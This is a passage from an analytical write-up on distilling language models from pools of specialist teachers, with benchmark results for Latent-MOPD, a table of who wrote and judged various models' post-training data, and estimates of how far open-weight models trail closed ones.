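| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 46.4 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 51.1 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 54.4 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) | 45.2 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.7 |
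| AIME 2024 (math) | 29.2 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 21.9 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Minerva (math and science) | 29.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Average | 38.1 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 54.4 |

The student beat the best specialist on five of the nine tests but was 5.7 points behind on AIME 2024. The logic specialist had the highest average of the three, at 51.6. The student's average was 2.8 points higher, but only 0.5 points higher when it learned from token probabilities alone, which fits the disappointing results for ordinary MOPD.

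This is close to self-improvement as defined here, because a pool of equally large models produced one that was better than any of them. The student generated all 7,936 training answers, and the only feedback came from the specialists. Fang and colleagues trained the weakest member instead of the best, but a developer would still end up with a better model.

However, the pool's knowledge came partly from outside. The specialists had gained their skills through reinforcement learning, and the base model had learned from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. So the experiment shows that a pool can combine skills its members already have, but not that it can keep producing new ones. Xiaomi suggests repeating the cycle by using more reinforcement learning to turn the student into new specialists. Checked answers would add new information in each cycle, but the published comparison covers only one round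 of distillation.

### Related and unrelated teachers

The specialists in these reports start from the same base model and learn different things. Models from unrelated developers, such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral, start from different weights and may also divide text into different tokens. One model might treat "unhappiness" as a single token while another splits it into three, so their token probabilities can't be compared directly.

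Models that share a vocabulary can still assign high probability to different tokens. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how many of the most likely next tokens a student and teacher have in common. When they share few, it is harder for the student to learn from the teacher.

Fang and colleagues also taught the same student with three separately trained 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows averages over the six tests they used with both groups of teachers. The student averaged 35.9 on these tests before training.

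| Teachers | Best single teacher's average | Student's average after Latent-MOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Three 1.5B specialists from the student's base model | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| Three separately trained 7B models | 65.2 | 43.5 |

The stronger teachers produced a much weaker student on all six tests. But the two groups of teachers differed in size as well as origin. The larger models may have been too far ahead of the student, or the student may have needed more than 62 updates to learn from them. The larger models were also all built on Qwen models, so they were more closely related than Gemma and Llama.

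A common origin also makes it possible to average the models' weights. When Fang and colleagues did this with the three small specialists, the merged model scored an average of 51.6 on the six tests without further training, slightly higher than the best specialist. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges specialists this way before distillation. Models with different architectures can't be merged this way.

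Related teachers can still interfere with each other. In one test, Fang and colleagues trained the student only on the specialists' hidden states from all layers. When each update used a single specialist, the student scored 91.7 on a set of math problems. When they mixed specialists within an update, the student's score fell from 84.1 to 9.8 by the thirtieth update.

Text avoids some of these difficulties because any model can read it. A developer with a pool of unrelated models can use Mixture-of-Agents or DPO, but the student then gets a finished answer or a preference instead of detailed feedback on every token it writes.

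### Who wrote and judged the data

Most of these developers used several sources, so the table gives only the main ones.

| Model | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Models from other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Mostly earlier versions of Llama 3 | People, a reward model and code tests | None named |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral, then an earlier Nemotron | A reward model trained on human ratings | Mixtral |
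| Qwen3 235B | QwQ-32B for the first reasoning examples | Answer checkers, people and other Qwen models | None named |
| OLMo 3 | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 | Model size for many DPO pairs; answer checkers and Qwen3 32B in reinforcement learning | Qwen and DeepSeek models |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | In-house specialists | Tests, other tools and an unnamed model | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Unclear for SFT; the model itself in later stages | Tests, rules, the model itself and its specialists | None named |
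| Kimi K3 | Unclear for SFT; the model itself in distillation | Nine in-house specialists in distillation | Unclear |

A developer that uses only in-house models can still depend on other developers' models. Xiaomi's specialist models generated most or all of MiMo's millions of SFT answers, but the account of that stage doesn't explain how those models were trained to answer. The judge could be Xiaomi's own model or a closed one. DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, and any recent web text in that data probably includes a lot of output from ChatGPT and other models.

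Less is known about the newest releases. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot improved K3 by using much more computing power in post-training. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the size, speed and benchmark scores of Amazon's open-weight model. Neither article identifies who wrote or judged the alignment data.

The reports also describe finished systems rather than controlled experiments. Xiaomi compared its student with the specialists that taught it, but this comparison can't show whether answers from a mixture of other open models would have worked better.

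### The gap between open and closed models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka estimated on December 3, 2026, using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months. He estimated that the best American open-weight model, Ergo, trailed them by about six months. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average gap of three months.

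How far open models lag depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from around spring 2026, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Open models may look better on public benchmarks partly because developers have tuned them for similar questions. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

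A narrower gap between open and closed models wouldn't show that open models can improve without stronger supervisors. Kimi K3.1 Pro used more computing power in post-training than K3, and K3 was larger than K2 and made better use of its pretraining. Some developers may also have trained on closed models' answers, as Anthropic and OpenAI allege. The gap could also narrow just because closed labs delay their next releases.

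The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's relatively weak math and cybersecurity skills could be signs of distillation. But K3's reinforcement learning focused on general, agentic and coding tasks, which could also explain its weaker math.

By Amazon's measurements, Ergo's base model predicts unseen code slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro's base model does, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead on three coding benchmarks. Kimi's lead may therefore come from its post-training, which could have used more computing power, better tasks or better teachers. To separate these causes, a developer would have to post-train the same base model with and without outside answers, using the same computing power each time.
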